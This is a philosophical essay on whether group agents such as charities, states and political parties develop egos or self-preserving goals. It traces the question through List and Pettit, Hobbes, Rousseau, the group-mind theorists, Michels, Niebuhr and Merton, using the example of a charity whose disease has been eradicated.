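# Can a collective mind be free of an ego? Group agency and self-interest

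## What a group agent is, and five things its ego could be

Philosophers use the term "group agent" for a group organised so that the whole has goals and judgments and acts on them. A relief charity is a familiar example. Suppose some doctors and donors founded one thirty years ago to rid a region of a parasitic disease, and it has succeeded. Nobody there has caught the disease for three years. The charity still has four hundred staff, a fleet of trucks, a trusted name and money in the bank. Its board of nine must decide whether to close it.

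A cynic would expect the board to find another disease. That expectation is more about the charity than about the nine people, any of whom might be glad to stop, and a cynic could as easily expect the same of a ministry or a university. It raises an old question in political philosophy and sociology, which philosophers of mind have lately taken up too. Must a group that can act as one also acquire an ego, meaning goals that favour itself or interests separate from those of its members? And can people even imagine a group that does not? The word "ego" makes both questions harder than necessary because it covers at least five things, and a charity could have some of them without the rest.

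### When a group counts as an agent

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) defines an agent by how it works and leaves open what it consists of. An agent has states that represent the world as it takes it to be, which function as beliefs, and states that represent the world as it would like it to be, which function as desires. It can also act on the world to pursue its desires in line with its beliefs. Dogs and robots meet these conditions. A thermostat barely does, though List sees little gain in describing it as an agent when a mechanical explanation will do. A group agent is a group that meets these conditions.

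The charity qualifies as a group agent. Its charter sets its purpose. Field clinics send in case counts, a medical committee reviews them, and the board adopts a finding. In the twentieth year, for example, the board might find that the disease survives in only two valleys. The charity then sends drugs and trucks there.

Besides pursuing a purpose, an agent must be flexible, meaning that it can keep pursuing a goal through significant changes of circumstance by changing what it does. A sunflower that tracks the sun lacks this flexibility, so it is not an agent. The example comes from Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, who developed this theory of groups together with List. Pettit applies the same test to a crowd on a beach who see a child drowning and form a human chain to reach it. They act together and succeed, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done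 if a life raft had been available, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. They have a plan, but they lack what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". The charity does have offices and procedures for deciding what to do next if a road washes out or a drug stops working, and they would go on working much as before if half the board retired.

A bond market fails to be an agent in a different way, because the market as a whole has no purpose and no procedure for settling on one. When a government passes a reckless budget, thousands of holders sell its bonds, each to protect their own money, and the government's borrowing costs rise. This reaction is fast and fairly predictable, and the prices carry real information, so it is tempting to write, as journalists do, that the market "punished" the government. But the market is a mere aggregate, a set of individuals whose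 actions add up to an effect without forming one agent. List's example of a mere aggregate is the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at the moment.

Ants and bees also form group agents, on Pettit's account, but by more or less mechanical programming. Human members have to go along knowingly, though they need not do so gladly or have a decent alternative. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation still counts. Members go along with a voice that speaks for the group. In the simplest model, which Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, one spokesperson provides it. More often the members construct it out of votes, committees and rules, and its verdicts can then differ from what most of them think. Either way, the voice forms the group's judgments rather than reporting on a group mind that already existed. The charity judges that the disease is gone because its board has resolved that it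 is.

### Five things "ego" could mean

The mildest of them is a representation of itself. The charity keeps accounts of its own spending, lists its own clinics and issues statements that begin "We believe". List sees no barrier to organising a group so that it has beliefs about its own beliefs, and Pettit argues that human groups which meet the other conditions will inevitably be able to commit themselves to their attitudes. Someone who fails to act on an intention they reported can plead that they misread their own mind or that they later changed it. In Pettit's terms, to *avow* an attitude is to give up the first excuse, and to *pledge* it is to give up both. A group can never use the first excuse, because its voice forms its attitudes rather than observing them, so whatever it declares about itself is an avowal. It can also pledge its intentions (though not its beliefs, which have to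 follow the evidence) when the reward for being trusted is large enough to make it keep its word.

Suppose the charity once pledged to its donors that it would close when the disease was gone. To make that pledge, it had to represent itself, its purpose and its own closure. An ego in this sense, as self-representation, would not stop the charity from closing.

A felt self requires much more, namely phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. There must be something it is like to be the charity, as there is something it is like to be a bat. List separates this from awareness, which groups can literally have. An investigating agency is aware of a piece of evidence if it holds the information and can access and report it. List's own university even becomes dormant in the vacation and alert again when there is a scandal. These examples don't settle whether a group feels anything.

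List tentatively answers that a group agent has little or no consciousness. The argument relies on integrated information theory, a disputed theory from neuroscience that ties consciousness to how far the parts of a system depend on one another. This can be measured by dividing the system in two, replacing one part's activity with random noise, and seeing how much disorder spreads to the other. In the human cortex, a great deal spreads wherever the division is made. The parts of an organisation depend on one another less. The charity's fundraising office would carry on for weeks if the clinics sent it nonsense, and List thinks that even a central board would keep much of its order if noise replaced some members, because the rest would go on reasoning. Someone who rejects the theory can reject the result. Eric Schwitzgebel, List's main opponent here, argues that if materialism is true, the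 United States is probably conscious. But if List is right, the charity lacks the dread of ending that people perhaps most readily picture when they picture an ego, though its staff may well feel it.

The cynic suspects a different kind of ego, a *final self-regarding goal*, which is a goal of preserving or enlarging oneself, held for its own sake. The definition of an agent does not require such a goal. Pettit allows that an agent may be so simple that it has only one goal, and gives the example of a robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright. Whether real organisations acquire a final self-regarding goal is an empirical question, and the charity is a good test case because the one purpose its survival served is gone. If the board's procedures now produce a decision to continue for no reason except continuing, and would have done so whatever new mission was available, then survival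 has become one of the charity's final goals.

For most of its life, however, the charity protected itself so that it could keep treating patients. It insured the trucks, built up a reserve and fought a lawsuit that might have bankrupted it. This is *instrumental self-preservation*, which means protecting oneself only because doing so serves some other goal. From outside it can look exactly like the final kind, but the two can lead to different choices. If a rival turned out to treat patients at half the cost and offered to take over the clinics, a charity that protected itself only for the patients' sake would hand the clinics over.

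The same difficulty affects the board's present decision. It might vote to take on a second disease because four hundred trained people and a working supply chain would do more good together than apart. That vote would keep the charity alive without any final self-regarding goal, but an outsider who saw only the press release could not tell whether the charity had such a goal.

The last thing a group's ego could be is its *group-level interests*, the things that are good or bad for the group and are not just the sum of what is good or bad for its members. These concern what is at stake for the charity, whatever it pursues. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, describes a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and stockholder gains, but it does not seem to follow that the company does. If that is right, the company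 may be a welfare subject, a being whose existence can go better or worse for it, and Takahashi thinks it would then be natural to credit it with self-interested reasons. Takahashi's argument does not require groups to feel anything. On a simple desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a being is better off when it gets what it wants, and an organised group has aims that can succeed or fail.

Philosophers disagree about how a group's good relates to the good of its members. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, distinguishes four views. The first is that there is no such thing as a group's good, which seems right for a crowd waiting outside a shop. The second is that a group's good is a mathematical function of its members' good, such as the average. The third is that it depends partly on its members' good and partly on something else, and the fourth is that it does not consist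 in their good at all. Wiland finds the fourth view plausible for a commercial firm, whose good might be profit, market share or success in its mission.

On the independent view, whether closing harms the charity depends on what is good for it. If its good lies in its mission, curing the last patient was the best thing that ever happened to it, and closing doesn't undo that success. Closing would be a disaster for it if its good lay in sheer size, but Wiland mentions that theory only as a clear example of an implausible one. The charity could therefore have interests of its own without having an interest in surviving. Even an interest in surviving would not by itself give it a claim on the board's attention. List accepts normative individualism, the view that groups matter morally only through their effects on individuals, and on that view the board may ignore the charity's own good.

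A group can have some of these five things without the others. The charity could have a charter, which it cannot amend, that dissolves it on the day health inspectors declare the region clear. Until then, it would represent itself and defend itself vigorously for the sake of its patients. It would have no final self-regarding goal, would probably feel nothing, and might or might not have interests. An ant colony is close to the reverse case. As Pettit describes it, the ants' programmed behaviour keeps the colony in existence through changes of nest site, food supply and enemies, and no ant or group of ants avows anything on its behalf.

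### Selfish members and a selfish whole

Whether a group is selfish is a separate question from whether its members are. Calling an organisation "self-serving" tends to confuse the two.

A charity can be unselfish even if everyone who works for it is selfish. Suppose its staff care only about their salaries. Pettit's conditions for membership allow this, since people can knowingly play their part in a group for the wage. If the charter requires the charity to close and the severance terms are fair, the staff will close it on schedule and look for other work.

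In the opposite case, all nine board members are devoted to the sick, and the rules require eight votes to dissolve the charity but only five to give it a new mission. Seven members sincerely believe that the money would save more lives elsewhere, but two sincerely disagree, so the charity stays open. A voting rule that favours the status quo does not by itself give the charity a goal. But suppose that the charity also adapts year after year, through several complete changes of board, hiring lobbyists when a minister threatens its licence and moving to another cause when donors tire of the current one. Then it meets Pettit's test of flexibility with survival as the purpose, and there is a good case for saying that the charity as a whole has a self-regarding goal that no member has.

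Inferring a group's character from that of its members commits the fallacy of composition. Wiland points out that every individual in a group may be doing well while the group is not. Similarly, a group may be selfish when its members are not, or the reverse. List remarks that corporations often fit the economists' model of a rational maximiser better than most humans do, "to a scarier extent". But fitting that model would not make a corporation selfish in the sense that matters for the charity, since it might maximise its shareholders' income rather than its own continuation.

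Another, simpler possibility is that the board keeps the charity open because its members like their salaries. The members are then using the charity to serve themselves, with money that could have gone to its purpose, although people would call the charity self-serving.

### The argument from imagination

The cynic might defend the prediction without any evidence about charities, by appealing to the limits of what people can picture. Set out in steps, this *argument from imagination* runs:

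1. People know minds only from their own case.
2. Their own minds are self-interested.
3. So they give an ego to every collective mind they imagine.
4. So a collective mind without an ego is inconceivable, or at least nobody has ever seriously considered one.

John Stuart Mill used the opening premise in the nineteenth century to justify the belief that other people have minds. He reasoned that other people have bodies like mine and behave in ways which, "in my own case", I know feelings to cause. Critics objected that this generalises from a single instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes the claim that my own mind is the only one I can *know* from the stronger claim that it is the only one I can *think about*. The argument from imagination needs something near the stronger claim, because a person who could not know other minds could still imagine strange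 ones.

"Self-interested", in the second premise, could have several of the five meanings, and all five apply to a human being. A person has a picture of themselves, has feelings, wants to go on living both for its own sake and to finish their work, and has a life that can go well or badly. Someone who models the charity on a person will attribute all five traits to it. This would explain why a board's reluctance to close the charity so readily brings to mind a creature that is afraid to die.

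The conclusion has a stronger and a weaker version, and an observation by the essayist Rao, in *Graph Minds*, bears on the weaker one. Rao notes that people happily imagine utopias of shared safety, plenty and feeling, but when they imagine sharing thought they come up with the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs its victims into a hive mind. Rao cannot think of one mainstream positive depiction of advanced collective thinking, and wonders how much of the fear is "unexamined egocentrism". But the fear is for the individual who gets absorbed, and a hive could provoke it without having an ego of its own. We would need evidence to know what writers and experimental subjects can actually imagine.

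Even at their strongest, the four steps show only that people cannot imagine a collective without an ego. To reach a conclusion about the charity, the cynic must also assume that what people cannot imagine cannot exist. List quotes a remark by the philosopher Bryce Huebner that casts doubt on this assumption. Huebner grants that a conscious collective is hard to imagine, but replies that it is just as hard to imagine consciousness in "a mass of neurons, skin, blood, bones, and chemicals", which is what a human being is. The weaker conclusion, that nobody has seriously considered a collective without an ego, is even further from showing that one could not exist. It might still matter in practice, because founders who never imagined their charity ending would be unlikely to write a closing date into its charter.

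## The common self in Hobbes, Rousseau and the group-mind theorists, 1651 to 1922

The title page of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War, shows the state as a giant whose body is made up of small men. In the text, however, Hobbes argues that a crowd has no will of its own and becomes a single person only when somebody represents it.

### Hobbes's borrowed person

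The word "person" comes from the Latin for an actor's mask, and Hobbes keeps the theatrical sense. People who speak for themselves are natural persons. Those who speak for somebody else are artificial persons, or "actors", and whoever owns the words is the "author". An actor can even speak for a thing, as a master does for a hospital or an overseer for a bridge. A bridge has no desires and can't authorise anybody, but its owners or governors may authorise the overseer to keep it in repair.

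The members of a multitude, unlike a bridge, can give authority themselves. It is as if each told each of the others that he gives up his right of governing himself to a certain man or assembly, provided that the other does the same. They then all accept as their own whatever that man or assembly does for their peace and defence. Hobbes writes that "it is the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" that makes them one. An assembly can represent them if its majority speaks for the whole, though an evenly split one is often mute. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, notes in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) that the chapter on persons has no counterpart in the earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory.

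Hobbes argues that people need a ruler because of their egos. Bees and ants live together without one, he says, partly because their common good does not differ from their private good, so each serves the nest by following its own appetite. But people compete for honour, and man's "Joy consisteth in comparing himselfe with other men", so they will not keep the peace unless some power frightens them into it.

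In Hobbes's account, the commonwealth has no goals that favour itself. Its purpose is the peace and defence of the people who set it up. But Hobbes admits that whoever bears the person of the people "beareth also his own naturall Person", and for the most part prefers his private interest when it conflicts with the public interest. The commonwealth therefore gets its unity from someone who has an ego, and it takes on that ego too.

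Hobbes accepts that a representative will have private interests, and looks for one whose interests coincide with the public's. He thinks a king comes closest, because no king can be rich or secure while his subjects are poor and weak. A corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war than from public prosperity. The argument works only as far as the interests coincide. Hobbes concedes that a king can strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, and replies only that an assembly can do the same. The subject cannot complain of a broken promise either, because the subjects made their covenant with one another and the king promised them nothing.

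For Hobbes, therefore, a self-serving state is just a self-serving sovereign. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, reports that Pettit calls this kind of theory "redundant realism". In such a theory, group agents exist, but every claim about them could equally be made about individuals.

### Rousseau's common self

A century later, the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau looked for a unity that no single person supplied. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argues that if one man enslaves any number of scattered individuals, the result is "an aggregation, but not an association". The master's interest is still private, and when he dies his empire falls apart like an oak burnt to ashes. Rousseau is answering the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that a people can give itself to a king. Rousseau objects that a group must already be a people before it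 can do this, so the act that made it a people must come first.

That act is a pact in which each person gives himself and all his rights to the whole community. Because everyone gives everything, the terms are the same for all, and nobody has an interest in making them harsh. Each person gains the same right over the others that he gives them over himself, so he puts himself under no one in particular. The pact makes the members a "moral and collective body" with its own life, its own will and a common self, which Rousseau calls a *moi commun*.

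Rousseau gave the phrase "common self" a more modest sense than "ego" in *A Discourse on Political Economy* (1755). He describes the self common to a living body or a state as the "reciprocal sensibility" of its parts, so that damage to one part soon registers in the rest. A state whose citizens merely live side by side has lost this common self. Rousseau compares the laws to a brain and the public income to blood, but warns that the comparison is inaccurate in some respects.

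Rousseau argues that the assembled people, whom he calls the Sovereign, "neither has nor can have any interest contrary to" those of its members, and therefore owes them no guarantee of good behaviour. This is a collective without an ego, at least towards its own members, and Rousseau proposed it as the basis of all legitimate government.

Rousseau argues that the Sovereign can have no interest contrary to its members' because it consists wholly of them. That reason does not establish this, since a board can consist wholly of devoted people and still keep a useless charity open. The pact itself offers a better reason, which is that people who must live under whatever they vote for have some motive to vote for tolerable laws.

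Because people vote partly for themselves, Rousseau distinguishes the *will of all*, which is the sum of what everyone privately wants, from the *general will*, which concerns only the common interest. The general will is what remains of the private wishes after removing "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another". Suppose ten households vote on a road. All of them want it mended, and each would also like it to bend towards its own gate. If the gates lie in every direction, the wishes for a bend cancel and only the shared wish to mend the road remains. But if six households agree beforehand on a route past their gates and vote as a block, nothing cancels their private wish, and the road goes where they want it. Rousseau says that there are then only as many votes as there are associations, and that once one association outweighs all the rest there is no general will. He would like citizens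 to be well informed but not to confer before they vote. If factions exist anyway, he thinks they should be numerous and equal.

Private wishes need not cancel out. If seven of the ten gates lie to the east, the road will bend east even without a plot. Rousseau can answer that the bend is not part of the general will, since it serves only seven households, but this makes the general will a standard that a vote may fail to meet. He accepts this, holding that the general will is always right but that the people is "often deceived". The general will is therefore free of ego partly by definition, and a real assembly may not be.

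### How a government acquires a self

Rousseau saw a greater danger in the government. The people can make laws but cannot apply them, because a law is general and applying it always means dealing with a particular case. They need the government to do this as their agent. Rousseau describes its members as mere officials who hold a commission that the people can limit, change or take back whenever they like.

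Rousseau argues that a government needs a self even though it exists only to serve the people. Its members cannot act together, or do the work it was set up for, unless it has "a particular personality" (*moi particulier*, a particular self), feelings that its members share, and a force and will directed at its own preservation. In practice this means councils, powers of decision, titles and privileges. At this stage self-preservation is instrumental, since the government protects itself in order to serve. The difficulty, Rousseau says, is to ensure that it is always ready to sacrifice itself to the people, and never the people to itself.

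Rousseau attributes three wills to each magistrate, his word for any member of the government. The private will seeks the magistrate's own advantage, the corporate will, shared with the other magistrates, seeks the advantage of the government, and the general will, shared with all citizens, seeks the common good. In a perfect order the general will would rule, the corporate will would have little influence and the private will none. In nature the private will is strongest and the general will weakest, because a will is more active the more concentrated it is. In a state of ten thousand, a citizen has one ten-thousandth of the sovereign authority and no particular task to perform with it, while a magistrate has a large share of a small body and something to do there nearly every day.

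Rousseau argues that adding magistrates makes a government less selfish but also slower. If one man governs, his private will and the corporate will merge, and the government is as vigorous as it can be but as far as possible from the general will. The corporate will merges with the general will when all the citizens govern, and the government is then feeble. A founder therefore has to choose some point between these extremes.

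Rousseau argues that however the founder sets up the government, it "continually exerts itself against the Sovereignty", and no other corporate will exists to hold it back. Sooner or later it suppresses the people it was meant to serve. He calls this an inherent defect, present from the birth of the state, as ageing is in the human body. The government as a body may seize the sovereign power, and its members then form a smaller state within the large one and rule everybody else. Alternatively, the magistrates may separately seize powers that they ought to exercise together. Rousseau thus distinguishes the selfishness of the group as a whole from the selfishness of its members.

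Rousseau's account is a good early theory of how an agent that people build to serve them acquires an interest of its own. It gives a mechanism that does not require wicked officials, and it allows the self-regarding goal to grow out of something the agent needed. But Rousseau calls the relations between the three wills "incontestable" and supports them mostly by general reasoning, citing Sparta and Rome as proof that even the best states perish.

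Rousseau also does not explain why magistrates would defend the government if the private will is the strongest of the three, since that will should sooner lead them to rob it. The corporate will can prevail only where magistrates benefit personally from the government's survival. Titles and privileges would have that effect, but Rousseau mentions them only as part of what a government needs and as compensation for troublesome offices.

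Rousseau's remedy is for the people to assemble on fixed dates that nobody can cancel, without waiting for a summons. As soon as they assemble, the government's authority lapses, and the humblest citizen is as sacred as the first magistrate. The stronger the government, the more often they should meet. Rousseau adds that rulers have always dreaded such assemblies and spare no "objections, difficulties, and promises" to prevent them.

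The relief charity whose disease has disappeared has no such date. Its board decides whether its own work should end, and the donors have no right to a meeting. Rousseau would share the cynic's expectation that the charity will find another disease, and could explain why. If the donors met every five years, and the board's mandate lapsed until they renewed it, there would be less reason to expect this. But Rousseau did not think any arrangement would work for ever, and writes that we should "not even dream" of making a government eternal.

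### General at home, particular abroad

Seven years before *The Social Contract*, Rousseau's *Discourse on Political Economy* had pointed out a limit of the general will. The state's will is general for its own members, but for other states and their members it becomes "a particular and individual will". A republic that governs itself well may therefore start an unjust war. The same holds for every smaller association. A resolution can be good for a senate or a priesthood but harmful to the country, so a devout priest or zealous senator may be a bad citizen. By this reasoning, the charity's decisions might be entirely fair to its staff and donors and still ruin a better charity in the next valley.

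Whether a collective has an ego thus depends partly on whether it is viewed from inside or outside. Rousseau's state has no interest against any of its members, but to outsiders it is, in the words of *The Social Contract*, "a simple being, an individual". Rousseau responds by treating the whole world as one great city, with the law of nature as its general will and the states as its citizens. But that city has no assembly, and he offers no way for it to hold one.

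Does the state want to survive for its own sake? Rousseau calls its own preservation the state's most important care. Elsewhere he says that the purpose of political association is the preservation and prosperity of its members, which would make the state's self-protection a means to that end. He knew that the state could perish while its members survived. In fragments on the state of war, which appear in English in *A Lasting Peace*, he calls the body politic "no more than a creation of reason" and says that if someone could dissolve the social compact at a stroke, the state would die without the loss of a single life.

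Suppose that a people would live longer and more comfortably as a province of a neighbouring kingdom. Rousseau says that its Sovereign cannot submit to another, because that would be self-annihilation. This looks like a final self-regarding goal, like that of a charity that refuses to hand its clinics to a cheaper rival. But he also argues that a people that promises simply to obey has a master and is no longer free. Even a merger with a larger republic would dilute every citizen's vote, and he holds that the larger the state, the less the liberty. If liberty is one of the things the state exists to protect, the refusal is still for the members' sake. This reading fits the texts better, though someone who cared more about comfort than self-rule would find the state's concern for its own survival hard to distinguish from an ego.

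### Real persons and group minds

In the nineteenth century the dispute moved into the law courts and the universities. One doctrine, which lawyers traced to Rome, made a corporation a *persona ficta*, a fictitious person created by the state. The German legal historian Otto von Gierke argued instead that a guild or a town was a real person with a will of its own, acting through its officers as a man acts through his hands, and that the state merely recognised it. The English historian Frederic William Maitland translated part of Gierke's work in 1900 as *Political Theories of the Middle Age*. The Spectator's 1901 review, *Mediæval Political Theory*, quoted Maitland's remark that the Roman texts were the law of "an unassociative people". It also quoted a medieval rule that any set of men who represent a corporation must themselves count as a corporation, which is close to Rousseau's point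 about governments.

Gierke's associations wanted to live by their own rules without asking the state's permission. That is an interest of the group, but not an especially selfish one. Maitland was more cautious. He held that if *n* people form an organised body, the law must recognise *n* + 1 persons or fail to recognise the body at all, and he left it to philosophers to say what the extra person was.

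The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet took over Rousseau's general will in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899). He distinguished what people happen to want from their "real will", which is what they would want if they thought everything through. He held that the institutions of the state express this real will, so the state wants for itself only what its members really want, and the two cannot conflict. No complaint could count against this view, because it implies that a citizen who protests has mistaken his own will. The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse attacked the doctrine in 1918, during the war with Germany, as a philosophy that turned the state into a god.

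William McDougall's *The Group Mind* (1920), a work of psychology, defined a group mind as an organised system of mental forces that no single member contained, such as the skills and traditions of an old army, which outlast its soldiers. McDougall did not believe in a collective consciousness above the members. The group mind depended on members having an idea of the group and extending their self-regard to it, so that an insult to the regiment hurt each soldier's pride. McDougall also thought that rivalry with other groups strengthened it. The group's desire for standing and survival therefore exists in its members. Such a group could be intensely self-regarding even if every member would gladly die for the others.

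### Perry's question

The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry thought the whole debate had skipped a prior question. In *Is There a Social Mind?* (1922), he observed that nobody calls an alphabet a collective letter, and asked why a whole composed of minds should be a mind. He distinguished four possible answers to the question of whether a society belongs to the same class of things as its members.

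A society might be a different type of thing from a person. Fourteen people in a lift may together weigh a ton, but a ton is not a unity in the way that a person is. Or a society might be the same type of thing on a larger scale, like the giant in *Leviathan*. Perry points out that the giant has no skin, and that medieval writers who matched the parts of society to the parts of a man ended up with something like a centipede, because the peasants were the feet and there were so many of them. Churchmen objected that having an emperor as well as a pope would give society two heads, but the emperor's party became strong enough to show that it did have two.

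The remaining answers are that society is a higher or a lower variety of the same type. Some algae illustrate the higher variety. They are colonies of single cells that have lost their independence and specialised, and the colony can do more than any one of them. An ant colony illustrates the lower variety. The biologist W. M. Wheeler had compared it to a huge single-celled animal, with the queen as its nucleus and the files of workers as the limbs it puts out and draws in. Perry remarks that such an animal is much simpler than an ant.

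Perry concluded that human groups are wholes of the lower variety. A modern citizen may be a farmer, a father, a Republican and a Mason at once, and none of these groups has the hold on him that a body has on its cells. A factory or an army sometimes comes close, but only by reducing its members to fractions of people. Groups grow, migrate, fight and keep up customs, but they are not self-conscious. Perry was inclined to say that they cannot act for a purpose, because the links between an aim and its means lie within a single nervous system.

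If so, a group wants nothing for itself in the sense that a person does, but it could still behave as though it did. Wheeler's ant colony resists dissolution and merging with other colonies, though it has no self to defend. So Perry's argument is much stronger against the claim that a group has a felt or reflective self than against the claim that it reliably preserves itself.

Perry's argument about purpose is the weakest part of his case. He admits that he cannot make the reasons fully clear, and his example is that three men cannot divide a syllogism so that each thinks one line. But the charity's clinics, medical committee and board do divide their reasoning about the disease. Perry could reply that the board members finally do the reasoning in their own heads, but on List and Pettit's definition an agent does not need a single nervous system.

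Perry also warned against personification. Calling a college one's *alma mater* is harmless while the college deserves devotion, but such language can keep people loyal to a group that no longer deserves it. A donor who imagines a charity as a creature that would suffer if it closed may keep giving long after its work is done.

The idea of a group mind lost support for several reasons. The war had made the worship of the state look dangerous. The idea's defenders also never explained how a group's mind could exist apart from its members. Townsend reports that Pettit, who traces this tradition to Hegel, rejects it as mysterious for the same reason. A group mind also seemed unnecessary. Perry noted that people behave differently in a crowd, but they also behave differently in water, and nobody invents a third being to explain that. Marriage changes a husband and a wife, but the changes are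 in the two individuals. In 1924 the American psychologist Floyd Allport went further, declaring that the psychology of groups was entirely a psychology of individuals.

Rousseau's theory of government does not require a group mind, only officials who meet more often than the citizens do, owe their rank to the body they sit in, and face no regular recall. By 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels had looked for such officials in Europe's socialist parties.

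## How organisations come to serve themselves: Michels, Niebuhr and the sociologists, 1911 to 2002

Michels belonged to the German Social Democrats from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), which describes them as the first socialist party in the world with a million members. The party campaigned for equality and democracy, which made it a hard test of the argument in his book *Political Parties* (1911). Rule by a few men would be unsurprising in a conservative party. In *Oligarchical Tendencies of Working-Class Organizations*, a chapter of the book, Michels wrote that if a few men ran a revolutionary party too, this was "conclusive proof" that organisation itself was the cause.

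### How a party becomes a livelihood

The argument starts from size. Ten thousand members cannot meet in one hall, hear one speaker or settle every quarrel among themselves, so they choose delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. In *Oligarchy*, a reprint of other parts of the book, Michels describes Italian farm workers who would elect a chief only by a four-fifths majority. Before their representative could negotiate with employers, every member had to sign a written authority. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. These methods fell out of use as the work became harder. A union secretary now had to know some law and write a good letter, and few factory workers had time to learn.

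The movement therefore trained specialists. From 1906 the German party ran a school in Berlin. The party paid the teachers, and the movement helped to support the students' families. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the movement and 49 found a job in it as soon as they finished. The other 40 returned to manual labour, often annoyed that the party had educated them and then sent them back.

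Officials with this training knew things that the members did not, and they also had something to lose. The party's early agents had kept their trades and taken at most a small, temporary payment, but their successors were full-time politicians. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, quote Michels's remark that for such people losing their position "would be a financial disaster". These politicians came to regard their office as their own property. If the members objected, the leaders could offer to resign, knowing that nobody was ready to replace them. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after falling out with their own members over a general strike, and the voters re-elected all but three of them.

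By this stage the officials' income depends on the party's existence. A frightened government can ban the party and seize its funds, so the officials avoid anything that might provoke it, including the revolution the party was supposed to bring about. Michels concluded that organisation turns from a means into an end. In a chapter he added for the 1915 English translation, he used this idea to explain why the German party had supported the war in 1914. He thought the party had given up its internationalism out of an instinct of self-preservation. But many German socialists were sincerely patriotic or afraid of Russia, which would explain their support just as well.

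Michels is best known for the sentence "Who says organization, says oligarchy". In his account, oligarchy leads to self-preservation mainly because the officials draw salaries. Rule by a few would not be enough by itself, since a small circle of rich volunteers could run a party for forty years and then dissolve it without losing any money. Rousseau described governments that come to serve themselves but did not explain why officials would defend the body they sit in, and the salary explains it. It also makes the party's apparent ego a by-product of the officials' own egos, since they want the party to continue much as miners want the mine to stay open.

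Later research suggests that Michels's iron law has exceptions. The best known is the American printers' union, which Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in the 1950s. It had two lasting factions that competed for office, and its leaders changed fairly often. Its officials earned little more than working printers, so an official who lost an election could return to the trade without losing much income. Michels's mechanism would predict more turnover under those conditions. But printers could also force a vote of the whole membership, and their odd working hours led them to befriend one another, which kept them talking about union politics. Tolbert and Hiatt point out that nobody can separate the effects of these conditions.

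### Niebuhr's selfish nations

People die for countries that pay them nothing, which salaries cannot explain. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave a different account of group selfishness in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). In a passage that Religion News Service quotes, he claims that every human group shows "more unrestrained egoism" than its members do in their personal relationships. He thought that groups were worse than individuals at checking their impulses, seeing beyond themselves and understanding what others need.

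Part of this egoism is just the sum of the members' own. Niebuhr thought that selfish impulses had a stronger effect when many people shared them than when each acted alone. The nation also gives people an outlet for ambitions they cannot satisfy on their own, so a clerk with no power over anybody can enjoy the power of the empire.

But Niebuhr also saw that citizens' unselfishness could make a nation selfish. "Patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism," he wrote. In the longer passage quoted in PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire*, he calls loyalty to the nation a high form of altruism compared with narrower loyalties. A soldier who leaves a farm and a family to fight is making a real sacrifice, and so feels virtuous and may not ask what the war is for. If millions of people give this kind of unqualified devotion, the government can use it more or less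 as it likes.

Niebuhr believed that ethical action requires self-criticism, and he thought nations were bad at it because they tend to punish their moral rebels along with their criminals. A person about to do something cruel may have second thoughts, but for a nation to have them, some of its citizens have to voice them, and the others are likely to take this for disloyalty.

Niebuhr also blamed the limits of human imagination, arguing that people cannot picture the interests of others as clearly as their own. Groups find this harder still, because they know each other mostly at second hand. The board of the relief charity knows its drivers and nurses by name, but it knows the patients whom another charity might treat with the same money only as a figure in a report. Even a board of unselfish people might then keep the charity open, because they can picture the harm of closing it more easily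 than the good. This differs from the cynic's argument that people cannot picture a collective without an ego, since the board could make this choice without ever thinking of the charity as having one.

These arguments show that citizens are selfish more clearly than they show that the nation has an ego. When citizens who want cheap land vote to take it from a neighbour, the selfishness is theirs. The patriots are a better case for a group ego, since they are not acting for themselves. But they want their nation to win, so the members still hold the goal, as they did in McDougall's regiment. The lack of self-criticism comes closest to being a fact about the nation as a whole, because it depends on whom other citizens listen to. Yet being unable to restrain itself does not give a nation a new goal. Niebuhr also applied his claim to classes and races, which are aggregates and so have no goals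 of their own, whatever harm their members do.

The claim that groups are worse than individuals also rests on an unfair comparison. Niebuhr compared how people treat their family and friends with how nations treat foreigners. Testing whether the group makes the difference requires comparing how a person and a group treat the same stranger, which psychologists later did in the laboratory. Niebuhr came to have second thoughts about the contrast, and in 1965 he repeated a friend's suggestion that *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Immoral Communities* would have been a better title for his book.

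### Rules and organisations that become ends

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to care more about a rule than about its purpose, which he called a displacement of goals. The office needs officials who reliably apply the rules, even when an exception looks harmless, so it rewards strict obedience with promotion and a pension. After some years the officials value obedience for its own sake, and they apply a rule even to cases that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

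Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. When Balchen applied for American citizenship, the Department of Labor ruled that he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, because he had been in Antarctica on an American expedition.

In this case the department had lost sight of its purpose but had not become selfish, since the ruling did not make it any larger or safer. Goal displacement can therefore leave a group with a habit but no ego. A charity whose clinics still send in a monthly form for a disease that no longer exists has displaced its goal in Merton's sense, but it might close tomorrow if told to. The cynic, by contrast, expects survival to replace the old purpose.

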